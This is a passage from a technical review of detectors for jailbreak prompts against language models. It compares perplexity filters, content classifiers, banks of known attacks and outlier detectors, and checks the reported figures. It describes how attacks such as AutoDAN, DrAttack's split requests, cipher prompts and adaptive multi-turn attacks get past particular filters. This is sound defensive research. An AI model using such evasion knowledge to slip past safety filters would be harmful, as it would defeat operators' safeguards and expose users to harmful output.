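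Checking responses against a list of refusal phrases can count an attack as successful when the model produced nothing harmful. Someone could reword "How much of an old apple tree can I prune in one winter without losing next year's fruit?" as "How much fruit can an old apple tree lose in one winter?" The two questions share a subject and most of their words, and an encoder may well give them a high similarity, but an answer to the second doesn't tell someone how much to prune. Similarly, a reworded harmful question may no longer ask for anything harmful. The model then has no reason to refuse, so the phrase list counts the attack as a success.

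For the close prompts, Li and colleagues counted a success only if the similarity to the question was above 0.70. This threshold gives some protection against a change of subject, but much less against a change in what the question asks for.

The list can also cause the opposite error. It includes common words such as "never", "illegal" and "Hello", so a fully harmful answer that contains one of them counts as a refusal.

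Without any jailbreak, the plain questions "succeeded" 1.4% of the time on Llama 2, 32% on Vicuna and 47% on Guanaco, which gives a sense of how loose the standard is. The two weaker models, Vicuna and Guanaco, may really have answered that many harmful questions, or many of their replies may have been vague or evasive in words that the list doesn't cover. Either way, so many plain questions succeeded on these two models that only Llama 2 offers a clear test of what disguise adds.

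Wang and colleagues, whose judge model counts only the most harmful and detailed answers as successes, found much lower rates. Without a filter, AutoDAN succeeded with 2% of their requests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whereas Li and colleagues had recorded 31% to 94% on their three models. The models and questions also differ, so the judge can't account for the whole gap. But a response can lack an apology without giving a detailed harmful answer, and Li and colleagues don't report checking for such answers. We therefore don't know how many of their close prompts kept their harmful intent. Finding out would require a judge that compares each response with the original question, and preferably a person who checks a sample of the rewordings.

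### Later tests of perplexity

Later work has tested the fluency measures more than the similarity scores. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity detector on the same three model families, with harmless prompts for comparison. On the 7-billion-parameter models, the AUC for AutoDAN's templates was between 0.75 and 0.82, which is clearly better than chance but far too weak for a filter that must rarely raise false alarms. For a set of hand-written jailbreak prompts, the AUC was about 0.53, close to chance.

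Some attacks reversed the ranking. Chen and colleagues also tested prompts that rely on unusual formats, such as ciphers. For one such attack, the AUC was 0.007 on Llama 2 and 0.027 on Vicuna, which means that almost every attack prompt had lower perplexity than almost every harmless one. An operator could catch these prompts by flagging low perplexity, but that rule would make the detector worse on AutoDAN's templates.

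*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled prompts from several attacks and removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. Only 213 of the garbled GCG prompts remained, compared with 1,038 AutoDAN prompts. Similarly, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found in *Breaking the Assumptions* that a perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 trials with public prompts.

A windowed perplexity filter did better on templates. *LatentBreak* (2025) measured the perplexity of every ten-token window in a prompt, kept the highest value, and set the threshold to flag 0.5% of harmless prompts. The filter cut the success rates of both the suffix attacks and AutoDAN to near zero, but rewordings that preserved the meaning of the request still succeeded at a substantial rate. AutoDAN's templates seem to contain short odd passages that an average over the whole prompt hides.

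This result is encouraging for the filter, but the false positive rate may differ on other traffic. As with chunks, a longer prompt has more chances to raise a false alarm, and code, tables and foreign names would produce many unusual windows.

The threshold also explains part of the disagreement between studies. Wang and colleagues' perplexity filter missed most GCG prompts, although Alon and Kamfonas caught nearly all of theirs. Wang and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their benchmark, which is lenient because short texts sometimes have very high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas used prompt length as a second signal, so their detector could treat a short high-perplexity prompt differently from a long one. The two studies also computed perplexity with different language models.

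### How content classifiers treat disguised requests

If a prompt stays close to a harmful question, the natural defense is a classifier that looks for harmful content. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between templates and disguised requests. They tested several attacks, including DrAttack, which splits a request into less noticeable parts. The table shows the share of each attack's prompts that passed the filter when it ran before the model.

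| Filter | AutoDAN prompts that passed | DrAttack prompts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 42% | 94% |
| Llama Guard | 48% | 84% |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 12% | 59% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 50% |
| GuardReasoner | 1% | 36% |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 13% | 13% |

WildGuard and GuardReasoner are language models that classify prompts, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before classifying a prompt. SelfDefend sends each prompt to a second language model. Its direct version searches the prompt for harmful passages, while its intent version first summarises what the user wants and then evaluates the summary.

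Five of the six filters let through far more of the divided requests than of the templates. The exception was the filter that restates the request before judging it. This fits the idea that disguise works by hiding the core question from the classifier, and that a filter does better if it recovers the question first. But this is only one comparison, with 100 harmful requests per attack, and the two versions of SelfDefend are the only pair of filters that differ mainly in whether they restate the request first.

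DrAttack also differs from a close rewording because it divides the request, which may leave no single passage that resembles the original question. A close rewording keeps the question in one piece and should be easier for a content classifier to recognise, so the pass rates in the table may be too pessimistic for prompts like those of Li and colleagues.

Prompts that passed a filter often still failed to obtain the requested content. Even without a filter, DrAttack succeeded with only 10% of the requests under Wang and colleagues' strict judge. The success rate stayed at 10% with Prompt Guard, and fell to 8% with WildGuard or GuardReasoner and to 1% with the intent version of SelfDefend.

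The stronger filters also wrongly flag some harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues measured false positives on everyday instructions and on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The direct version of SelfDefend flagged 22% of the harmful-sounding prompts, and the researchers list SelfDefend's intent version, WildGuard and GuardReasoner among the other filters with comparatively high false positive rates.

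All of these figures probably overstate how well the defences work against an adaptive attacker. Attacks already have to keep perplexity low in practice, according to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024). Wang and colleagues tested 13 filter set-ups, and an adaptive attack over several turns succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of them.

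## Benchmarks of detectors that compare prompts with known attacks

The success of a detector that compares prompts with known attacks depends on how closely new attacks resemble the stored ones, and on how many harmless prompts resemble them too. The detector doesn't need the core question or odd wording to catch an attack.

### Nearest-neighbour matching

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested the simplest version. With every embedding scaled to length one, the detector handles a new prompt x as follows:

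1. It computes the prompt's embedding f(x).
2. It multiplies f(x) with each stored embedding c, which gives one cosine similarity per stored attack.
3. It keeps the highest of these as the prompt's score, s(x) = max f(x) · c.
4. It blocks the prompt if s(x) is at or above the threshold.

A prompt's score is its highest similarity to any stored attack. If a prompt has similarities of 0.41, 0.57 and 0.83 to three stored attacks, its score is 0.83, and a detector with a threshold of 0.80 blocks it.

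Embeddings of length one lie on the surface of a sphere, where a cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. With 0.80 as the threshold, the detector blocks any prompt within about 37 degrees of a stored attack, so each stored attack covers a round patch of the sphere. Adding an attack to the bank adds a patch, which can't reduce the number of attacks caught or harmless prompts flagged if the threshold stays the same.

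Like kNNGuard, a detector that Galinkin and Sablotny tested in 2024 also stored harmless prompts. It used the 1, 3, 5 or 10 nearest stored prompts, counting jailbreaks as positive and harmless prompts as negative and averaging the results. They found cosine similarity far better than ordinary straight-line distance, which is odd, because for vectors of length one

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

and both measures put the neighbours in the same order. The difference must come from embeddings of unequal length or from the way the researchers turned distances into scores.

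### Classifiers and prototypes

A classifier applies a learned rule instead of comparing a prompt with individual attacks. Logistic regression, the simplest common choice, multiplies each number in the prompt's embedding by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is harmful. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which compares a series of individual numbers from the embedding with cut-offs.

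Prototypes are a compromise between a bank and a classifier. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, group the harmful training examples into clusters and store the average of each cluster as a prototype. They do the same for the harmless examples, with between 4 and 12 clusters per class. Let dₕ be a new prompt's cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b its distance to the nearest harmless one. The harm score is

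p = 1 / (1 + exp((dₕ − d_b) / T))

where T is a setting that controls how sharply the score changes. With dₕ = 0.3 and d_b = 0.5, the score is 0.88 if T is 0.1 and 0.55 if T is 1. The detector blocks the prompt if p reaches a threshold τ, which is the same as requiring

d_b − dₕ ≥ T ln(τ / (1 − τ))

The detector classifies a prompt by comparing the difference between its distances to the two prototypes with a single cut-off. At τ = 0.5 the cut-off is zero, so the prompt gets the label of the nearer prototype.

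Qiu and Li train the encoder further on pairs of examples before building the prototypes. This training moves two examples closer together if both are harmful or both are harmless, and farther apart if they are mixed. Much of the method's strength comes from this step, which raised the prototype detector's accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points on four datasets. Dividing the harmful examples into ever more distinct groups didn't help. On WildGuardMix, a collection of plain and disguised prompts, five rounds of this lowered the AUC from 0.986 to 0.961.

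### A bank of 13,811 attacks

Alanova and colleagues took their bank from the training part of the public Prompt Injection Safety dataset. They started with 15,237 prompts labelled unsafe and removed duplicates, malformed prompts and very short ones. They kept only prompts that at least one of two other safety classifiers flagged as unsafe. This left 13,811 prompts, all in English.

The main encoder was BGE-M3, a multilingual model that should give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. The researchers tested English prompts and translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which they made with both Google Translate and M2M100, a smaller public translation model. They didn't translate the bank. The table gives the results for BGE-M3, and recall is measured at a false positive rate of at most 1%.

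| Benchmark | English AUC | English recall | Recall after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Safety | 0.829 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Safe-Guard | 0.993 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Safe-Guard consists mostly of prompt injections and jailbreaks in familiar templates, and the bank detects these well, even across languages. It misses nearly all of the wide range of unsafe content in Aegis 2.0. Results were similar with two other encoders, multilingual-e5-large and jina-embeddings-v3, which caught 94% to 95% of the English attacks in Safe-Guard and about 4% in Aegis.

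Recall is low on Prompt Injection Safety, even though the bank comes from the same dataset, because many harmless prompts there are close to the bank, as the attacks are. At a threshold of 0.725, the detector flagged 78% of the English attacks and 28% of the harmless prompts. Flagging only about 1% of the harmless prompts required a threshold of 0.79, at which the detector missed most attacks. On Safe-Guard, a threshold of 0.68 was enough, because few harmless prompts there resemble an attack.

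The attacks in Aegis are not very similar to those in the bank. Even at a threshold of 0.62, the detector caught only half of them, while flagging 29% of the harmless prompts. This is partly because the test data doesn't suit this kind of detector. Many of the unsafe prompts in Aegis don't follow a jailbreak template, and JailbreakBench contributes 100 harmful instructions rather than finished jailbreaks. A bank of known attacks isn't suited to detecting direct requests, but the low recall still matters because an operator has to stop those requests somehow.

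Some of the reported figures conflict. For English prompts on JailbreakBench, the paper gives an AUC of 0.618 in one place and 0.719 in another. For translated prompts on Safe-Guard, it gives 0.85 to 0.88 in one place and 0.98 to 0.99 in another. The higher Safe-Guard values are more believable. For example, on prompts that M2M100 translated into Russian, the detector reportedly caught 93.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 4.6%. Those rates imply an AUC of at least 0.931 × 0.954, or about 0.89, so the lower figure of 0.854 can't come from the same scores.

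### One threshold for all traffic

The recall figures at 1% also depend on choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark. For English prompts, these thresholds ranged from 0.68 on Safe-Guard to 0.81 on JailbreakBench and Aegis. An operator can't do the same, because real prompts aren't labeled by dataset.

Alanova and colleagues therefore propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages and say it keeps false positives low in most cases. Their results support that claim only for Safe-Guard. On Prompt Injection Safety, a threshold of 0.725 already flagged 28% of harmless English prompts, so 0.66 must flag at least as many. On JailbreakBench, a threshold of 0.666 flagged 36% of the harmless prompts that Google had translated into Chinese.

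The size of the bank also affects the threshold. When the researchers went from a quarter of the bank to the whole bank, recall on the English prompts of Prompt Injection Safety rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, and the false positive rate rose from 63% to 80%. On Aegis, recall rose from 17% to 29% and the false positive rate from 5.5% to 11.8%. At a fixed threshold, some increase in both is almost inevitable, because a new entry can raise a prompt's highest similarity but never lower it. A fair test of whether a larger bank is better would reset the threshold for each bank size to keep the false positive rate the same. The reported comparison doesn't do this, so operators can't use it to decide whether collecting more attacks is worth the effort.

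### The cost of a 1% false positive rate

If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless prompts. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 9,990 of the harmless prompts.

| Attacks resemble those in | Recall | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 91.9% | 919 | 81 | 9,990 | 11 |
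| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 33 | 967 | 9,990 | 303 |

Even in the favourable case, only about 8% of the blocked prompts are attacks. For half of the blocked prompts to be attacks at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Measuring such a low false positive rate requires many harmless prompts. JailbreakBench has 100, so a single false alarm gives a measured rate of 1%, while the true rate could still be above 5%. With 10,000 harmless prompts, a detector with a true rate of 0.09% would raise about nine false alarms, enough for a rough estimate.

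The false alarms do less damage if the operator sends flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of refusing them outright. In the favourable case, that classifier would have to check about 10,900 of the million prompts. Alanova and colleagues recommend such a combination. However, the second classifier can't catch attacks that the first detector missed, and in the Aegis case the first detector misses almost all attacks.

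### How a 96% cut in successful attacks came about

Alanova and colleagues also placed the detector in front of three language models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and counted the harmful answers with and without it. On average, the detector reduced successful attacks by 96.2% on Prompt Injection Safety, 50.0% on Safe-Guard, 43.7% on JailbreakBench and 18.6% on Aegis. On Prompt Injection Safety, where the reduction was largest, the detector's recall at a 1% false positive rate was only about a quarter.

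The detector can't have been running at a 1% false positive rate when it screened prompts for Qwen3-4B. At that rate, its recall on the 500 attacks that M2M100 had translated into Russian was 22.2%, so it would have blocked only about 111 of them. It must have blocked at least 209, because Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 214 of the attacks without the detector and to 5 with it.

The paper doesn't state the threshold for this test, but the results show how many attacks got past the detector. The 5 successful attacks were 62.5% of those that got through, so 8 got through and the detector blocked 492. For the other translations with at least one successful attack, the same calculation gives 4 to 14 attacks that got through, so the detector blocked 97% to 99%.

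Such high recall probably came with many false alarms. In the test of bank sizes, the full bank caught 82% of these Russian attacks and flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. A lower threshold would catch more attacks and flag at least as many harmless prompts. Alternatively, the 500 attacks may have been unusually close to the bank. The bank came from the same dataset, so if it contained some of these attacks, their translations could have matched their own originals. In either case, the 96.2% reduction isn't evidence of what an operator could achieve against new attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

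The results on the other benchmarks are easier to reconcile. The numbers of translated JailbreakBench prompts that passed match those in the test of bank sizes, in which the detector flagged 32% to 46% of the harmless prompts. The numbers for translated Aegis prompts also match closely, at false positive rates of 7% to 10%.

The Safe-Guard results show why recall can overstate the benefit of a filter. On the Russian prompts from M2M100, the detector blocked about 358 of 500 attacks (72%), but successful attacks against Qwen3-4B fell by only 53%, from 94 to 44. Without the filter, the model gave harmful answers to 31% of the attacks that the detector missed, which least resembled the bank, and to 14% of those it blocked.

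These averages cover three models but probably not three independent sets of measurements. On Aegis, five of the seven rows of attack counts are identical for Qwen and Llama, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. All three models are also small or old by 2026 standards, so the counts are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed against a current commercial system.

### Classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

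A trained classifier can learn which differences between prompts matter, whereas comparing prompts with a bank of known attacks treats every kind of similarity alike. In Galinkin and Sablotny's comparison, the best nearest-neighbour detector caught 88% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 3.1%. A random forest using Snowflake's embeddings caught fewer jailbreaks (78%) but had a lower false positive rate (0.9%).

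Their training collection contained 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks, most of them from a public set known as DAN ("Do Anything Now"). They tested on a held-out fifth of the collection and on two outside datasets. The table shows recall followed by the false positive rate. NVE5 is an encoder from NVIDIA, where both researchers worked.

| Detector | Held-back prompts | JailbreakHub | ToxicChat |
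|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Snowflake embeddings | 78% / 0.9% | 96% / 0.4% | 19% / 0.2% |
| Random forest, NVE5 embeddings | 76% / 0.9% | 99.7% / 14.3% | 70% / 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 88% / 19.7% | 96% / 50.7% | 81% / 2.0% |

The Snowflake detector's excellent result on JailbreakHub may be inflated, because JailbreakHub and the DAN prompts come from the same earlier study. The detector did better there than on its own held-back prompts, as one would expect if JailbreakHub contained many of its training examples. On ToxicChat, it missed 81% of the jailbreaks, which are a small minority among ordinary and merely offensive prompts. Prompt Guard did much better than either forest on ToxicChat but had far too many false positives on the other two datasets, so which detector seems best depends on the dataset.

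A random split of a single collection can hide this problem. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) combines six public datasets into 467,057 distinct prompts, 23.5% of them malicious. One dataset supplied 97% of the prompts before deduplication. Ayub and Majumdar trained their detectors on a random 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, so the test prompts had the same sources, topics and formats as the training prompts. The best detector, a random forest with OpenAI embeddings, still had an AUC of only 0.764.

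The paper also reports a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.870 for this detector, where precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. These figures are hard to square with the AUC if they describe attacks alone. They make sense if they are averages over both classes, weighted by class size, and if the AUC comes from yes-or-no decisions instead of graded scores. The weighted recall is then the share of all prompts that the detector classified correctly. The AUC is the average of the recall on attacks, r, and the share of harmless prompts allowed, 1 − f, where f is the false positive rate:

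0.235r + 0.765(1 − f) = 0.870

(r + 1 − f) / 2 = 0.764

The solution is r ≈ 0.56 and f ≈ 0.04. These values also reproduce the reported precision, and the same calculation reproduces the precision of another classifier in the paper. The detector therefore probably caught about 56% of attacks, not 87%. An AUC based on graded scores would probably have been higher than 0.764, because yes-or-no decisions discard the ranking among prompts that receive the same decision.

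Qiu and Li tested the effect of unfamiliar data more systematically. They trained a detector on each of four datasets, tested it on the same dataset, and then applied it unchanged to the other three. The prototype detector had an AUC between 0.88 and 0.99 on its own dataset, but averaged 0.77 over the 12 transfers to another dataset. The average is 0.73 without the two transfers between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which share some prompts.

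Part of this drop is due to how one dataset, BeaverTailsQA, is labeled. Its labels depend on the answer as well as the question, so the task is different for a detector trained on prompts alone. But the average is still only 0.74 when every transfer to or from BeaverTailsQA is also left out.

The results on WildJailbreak are more encouraging. Every test example is written in the style of an attack, but 48% have no harmful intent, so a detector can't succeed just by detecting an attack template. The prototype detector had an AUC of 0.99, with a false positive rate of 4.9% and a recall of 95%. After suitable training, embeddings can evidently separate harmful from harmless prompts even when both are written like jailbreaks. The same detector had an AUC of only 0.78 on TomGibbs, a set of attacks that use word-substitution ciphers, which suggests that some of what it learned is specific to WildJailbreak.

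A classifier trained on the same retrained embeddings performed much like the prototypes. On average over the 12 transfers, the classifier missed 17% of harmful examples and flagged 47% of harmless ones, while the prototypes missed 26% and flagged 33%. Qiu and Li chose all thresholds on data from the original dataset, which is the right way to test detectors on unfamiliar attacks. At these error rates, either detector would need a new threshold to be usable.

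### Thresholds chosen after the attacks

The results for Reflex-Guard, an embedding filter by Ahmed and colleagues, depend heavily on when they chose the threshold. They trained it on 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's tests of its own models and 13,000 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. They tested it on 2,568 harmful prompts from three other sources and another 2,000 AlpacaEval instructions. At the default threshold of 0.25, the best classifier caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts.

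Although the harmful test prompts are new to the classifier, every harmless prompt in training and testing comes from AlpacaEval, so the classifier could partly rely on that source's style. In addition, 800 of the harmful test prompts are in Bengali, but none of the harmless ones are. A filter that blocked all Bengali text would therefore catch 31% of the harmful test set with no false alarms.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested particular kinds of attack. At the default threshold, the filter caught all 60 prompts with garbled endings, which had an average harm score of 0.79. With only 60 prompts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. The filter missed all 60 split requests at the default threshold. A threshold of 0.03 caught them all, but the researchers chose that value using the same prompts. The filter caught 75% of the split requests at 0.04, 58% at 0.05 and none at 0.07.

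The claim that the lower threshold causes no false alarms contradicts the main results. At a threshold of 0.25, the classifier had 95.9% recall, 95.2% precision and 95.4% accuracy on the main test set, which implies that it flagged roughly 105 to 125 of the 2,000 harmless prompts. Yet the paper also states that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, so a threshold of 0.03 flags none. Lowering the threshold can't reduce the number of flagged prompts, so these statements can't both be true of the same 2,000 prompts. If the main results are right, the false positive rate at 0.03 is at least 5%, or about 50,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

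To show that a lower threshold works, researchers would have to choose it using one set of split requests, then test it on another set, preferably from a different attack, and on harmless prompts in a similar style.

### Similarity to allowed questions

Some services can instead compare prompts with stored examples of questions they are meant to answer. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi tested this for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. Their topic filter is meant to reject anything off the subject before a costly language model processes it, so it might reject questions about ADHD and dangerous requests as well as jailbreaks.

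The researchers compared a centroid method with a support vector machine. The centroid method averaged the embeddings of 86 allowed questions and rejected any prompt whose cosine similarity to this average was too low. They trained the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, on the same 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones. When they disguised off-topic questions with export-control vocabulary, the centroid method rejected them more reliably than the classifier. With the strongest encoders, a filter built on Japanese examples also worked on English questions, but results varied greatly between encoders.

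The centroid may have done better than the classifier because its cut-off was stricter, rather than because centroids are inherently harder to fool. For an embedding of length one, similarity to a centroid is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, just like this classifier's score, so the two methods differ only in their weights and cut-offs. The researchers chose the centroid's cut-off for its accuracy on the 172 training questions. They measured success by the share of off-topic questions rejected, so a filter that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. They used all 86 allowed questions in training, which left none to test how often the filter would reject a new, legitimate question.

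Detection is easier for a narrow service because its permitted questions are fairly alike. A general assistant's ordinary prompts do not cluster in this way, so a detector that learns their whole range needs a more flexible model.

### Correcting uneven embeddings

All of these detectors rely on the directions of embeddings. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, found that the embeddings of most texts cluster around a common average direction, and that attackers can exploit this to mislead embedding-based filters. This clustering also helps explain why unrelated sentences often have high cosine similarities.

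Liang and colleagues propose to correct the bias without retraining the encoder. The correction, renormalization, removes the average from each embedding and scales the result back to length one. If m is the average embedding of a large sample of texts, an embedding e becomes

e′ = (e − m) / ‖e − m‖

Subtracting the average embedding stops what two texts share with every other text from counting as similarity between them. For example, two texts with embeddings u = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and v = (0.8, 0, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which comes entirely from the first coordinate. If the average embedding is m = (0.8, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6). Scaling these to length 1 gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of 0.

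Liang and colleagues found that a little over 100 Wikipedia entries were enough to estimate the average direction accurately. An operator would probably want to sample the service's own traffic instead, because the average for encyclopedia articles may differ from the average for chat prompts or code. The operator also has to apply the same correction to every embedding in the bank. Because the correction changes the scale of the similarities, the operator then has to choose a new threshold and retrain any classifier trained on the old embeddings.

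Renormalization removes a weakness that all prompts share, but it adds no information about attacks missing from the bank. An attacker who knows about it could also look for weaknesses in the renormalized embeddings, so tests of renormalization should include attacks designed against it.

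## Benchmarks of detectors that learn only ordinary prompts

A bank of known attacks catches only attacks that resemble those in it, so its operator has to keep adding new ones. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours attackers, who need to find only one kind of prompt that the defender hasn't collected. They propose modelling acceptable prompts instead and flagging whatever departs from them. In their view, ordinary requests occupy a fairly compact region of the embedding space, while an attack has to depart from natural language to exploit a weakness in the model. A detector that has learned the ordinary region should therefore catch new attacks without having seen any attacks before.

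There is good evidence that filters are worse at blocking unfamiliar attacks. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard on 100 unsafe prompts, first in plain words and then in three disguised forms. The filter blocked 72% of the plain prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the prompts in the three disguised forms. The claim that attacks must depart from natural language is weaker, because the close prompts of Li and colleagues were short and grammatical and had few outlier words.

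### Two outlier scores for a whole prompt

The detectors in this section give the whole prompt one outlier score, usually based on its embedding, whereas ONION looks for single words that don't fit.

The simplest score is the distance to the nearest stored neighbours. Let z be the new prompt's embedding and z₍ₖ₎ the k-th nearest embedding in a store of ordinary prompts. The score is

dₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

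If k is 3 and the three nearest stored prompts have cosine similarities of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82 to the new one, the score is the distance to the third. For embeddings of length one, that is √(2 − 2 × 0.82) = 0.60. Using the third neighbour instead of the first prevents one strange stored prompt from making a similar new prompt look normal. Unlike a known-attack bank, the detector blocks prompts that are far from everything in the store.

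The second score, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a prompt is from the average, scaled by how much ordinary prompts vary in each direction:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the average embedding of the ordinary prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those embeddings, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together.

Take embeddings with only two numbers, an average of (0, 0), and no correlation between the numbers. Let the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, be 4 for the first number and 1 for the second. For a point (x, y) the formula becomes

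D = √((x/4)² + (y/1)²)

A prompt at (6, 0) has a plain distance of 6 from the average but a Mahalanobis distance of only 1.5, because ordinary prompts vary widely in that direction. A prompt at (0, 3) has a distance of 3 on both measures. With a cut-off of 5, a detector using plain distance would flag the first prompt and pass the second, although the second is more unusual.

Real embeddings are harder to model. The covariance matrix for embeddings of 1,024 numbers has 524,800 distinct entries, so a detector needs either many ordinary prompts to estimate them or a simplified matrix.

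In high dimensions, typical prompts can also lie far from the average. If the embedding's 1,024 numbers were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, about 90% of prompts would lie at a distance of 30.8 to 33.2 from the average, and almost none would lie near it. Ganguly and colleagues found this hollow shell pattern in the embeddings of 10,000 everyday instructions. A prompt very close to the average would therefore be atypical, but both scores would rate it as normal.

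### How Trust The Typical scores a prompt

The detector in *Trust The Typical*, called T3, doesn't use either distance directly. It compares a reference set of ordinary prompts with a set of prompts under test. Around each reference prompt, it draws a ball that just reaches the k-th nearest other reference prompt. Around each test prompt, it draws a ball that just reaches the k-th nearest other test prompt. It then calculates four features for each test prompt:

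| Feature | Value for a test prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies inside any reference ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | The number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the test prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 |

In this table, precision and recall are geometric features and don't measure how many attacks the detector catches. T3 calculates all four features with three encoders, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. It then estimates how common each combination is among ordinary prompts and gives prompts with rare combinations high outlier scores. One version uses a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped clusters. The other uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the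 ordinary examples.

The last two features depend on which other prompts are in the test. Harmful prompts in a benchmark often resemble one another, so the ball around each one may be small and contain no ordinary prompts. If the same prompt arrived alone among ordinary traffic, its nearest neighbours in the test set would be ordinary prompts, and its ball would be larger. The number of test prompts, n, also matters. For ordinary prompts, the expected value of the recall feature is k/n. If k is 5, that is 0.0005 for 10,000 prompts and 0.16 for a batch of 32.

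Much of T3's accuracy comes from these two features. Ganguly and colleagues report an error rate of about 20% to 35% on a group of benchmarks with precision and density alone, and about 1% to 2% with all four features. A fair test for a live service would score each attack in a batch of otherwise ordinary prompts.

The main training set has about 40,000 prompts, none of them harmful according to the researchers. The main text lists three public collections of instructions and conversations as sources, Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The appendix adds a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf. But the researchers also write that the supposedly safe examples in hh-rlhf contain extensive toxic content, including lists of profanities. If hh-rlhf was in the training set, some of the "ordinary" prompts contained toxic content.

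T3 needs few training examples and little computing time. Its AUC came close to 0.90 after training on about 1,000 ordinary prompts. When it also checked a model's answers every 20 tokens during generation, it added 6% to the time needed to process 5,000 prompts.

### The claim of up to 40 times fewer false positives

Ganguly and colleagues count 18 benchmarks, which cover toxic comments, hate speech, harmful requests, other languages, specialised fields such as programming, and harmless prompts that sound harmful. They claim that their method produces up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models.

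The clearest example behind this claim is OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts. T3 had an error rate of 2.0% on it, against 75.2% for a safety classifier called DuoGuard, a 37-fold difference. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter, did better than DuoGuard, with a rate of 51.7%, so T3's advantage over it was 26-fold. On another hate speech collection, T3's advantage over Perspective API was only threefold.

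More importantly, the harmless prompts in this comparison were instructions from the same sources as the training data. A detector could separate them from OffensEval's social media posts by recognising that the posts aren't instructions. How often T3 would flag a harmless post is unknown. The same problem affects the results for specialised fields, where the paper reports 40- to 100-fold gains. Prompts that break programming rules stand out from general instructions, but harmless programming questions might also stand out.

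The advantage is much smaller for harmful requests. T3 did best on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, with an error rate of 15.8%, about a quarter of the rate for the safety classifier PolyGuard. On HarmBench, another such set, Llama Guard's error rate was 36.0%, lower than T3's 58.5%.

It also seems that these error rates aren't false positive rates. The paper defines them as the share of harmless prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. In one small test with 46 attacks and 250 harmless prompts, the reported rate is 4.35%. That is exactly 2 out of 46, and no whole number out of 250 gives it. In another test, with 600 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts, the rate of 22.17% is 133 out of 600, and again no whole number out of 1,500 fits. The figures are therefore probably the share of attacks missed when the detector flags 5% of harmless prompts. In that case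 the headline claim is about missed attacks, and subtracting each figure from 100% gives T3's recall at a 5% false positive rate:

| Benchmark | Recall, Gaussian mixture | Recall, one-class support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| OR-Bench | 77.8% | 74.8% |
| WildGuardMix, human-labelled part | 61.9% | 63.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 46.4% | 54.6% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 41.0% | 32.0% |
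| HarmBench | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| BeaverTails | 21.5% | 12.4% |
| XSTest | 18.6% | 12.4% |

Even at this high false positive rate, T3 misses most of the harmful prompts in several of these sets.

The OR-Bench result is the most informative about false alarms, because the benchmark's harmless prompts touch on sensitive subjects and language models often refuse them by mistake. T3 trained on 3,500 of these prompts and was then tested on separating 1,500 others from openly toxic ones. It did fairly well, although Llama Guard had a lower error rate, at 14.8%. An operator who can collect such borderline prompts from a service's own users might get similar results with T3.

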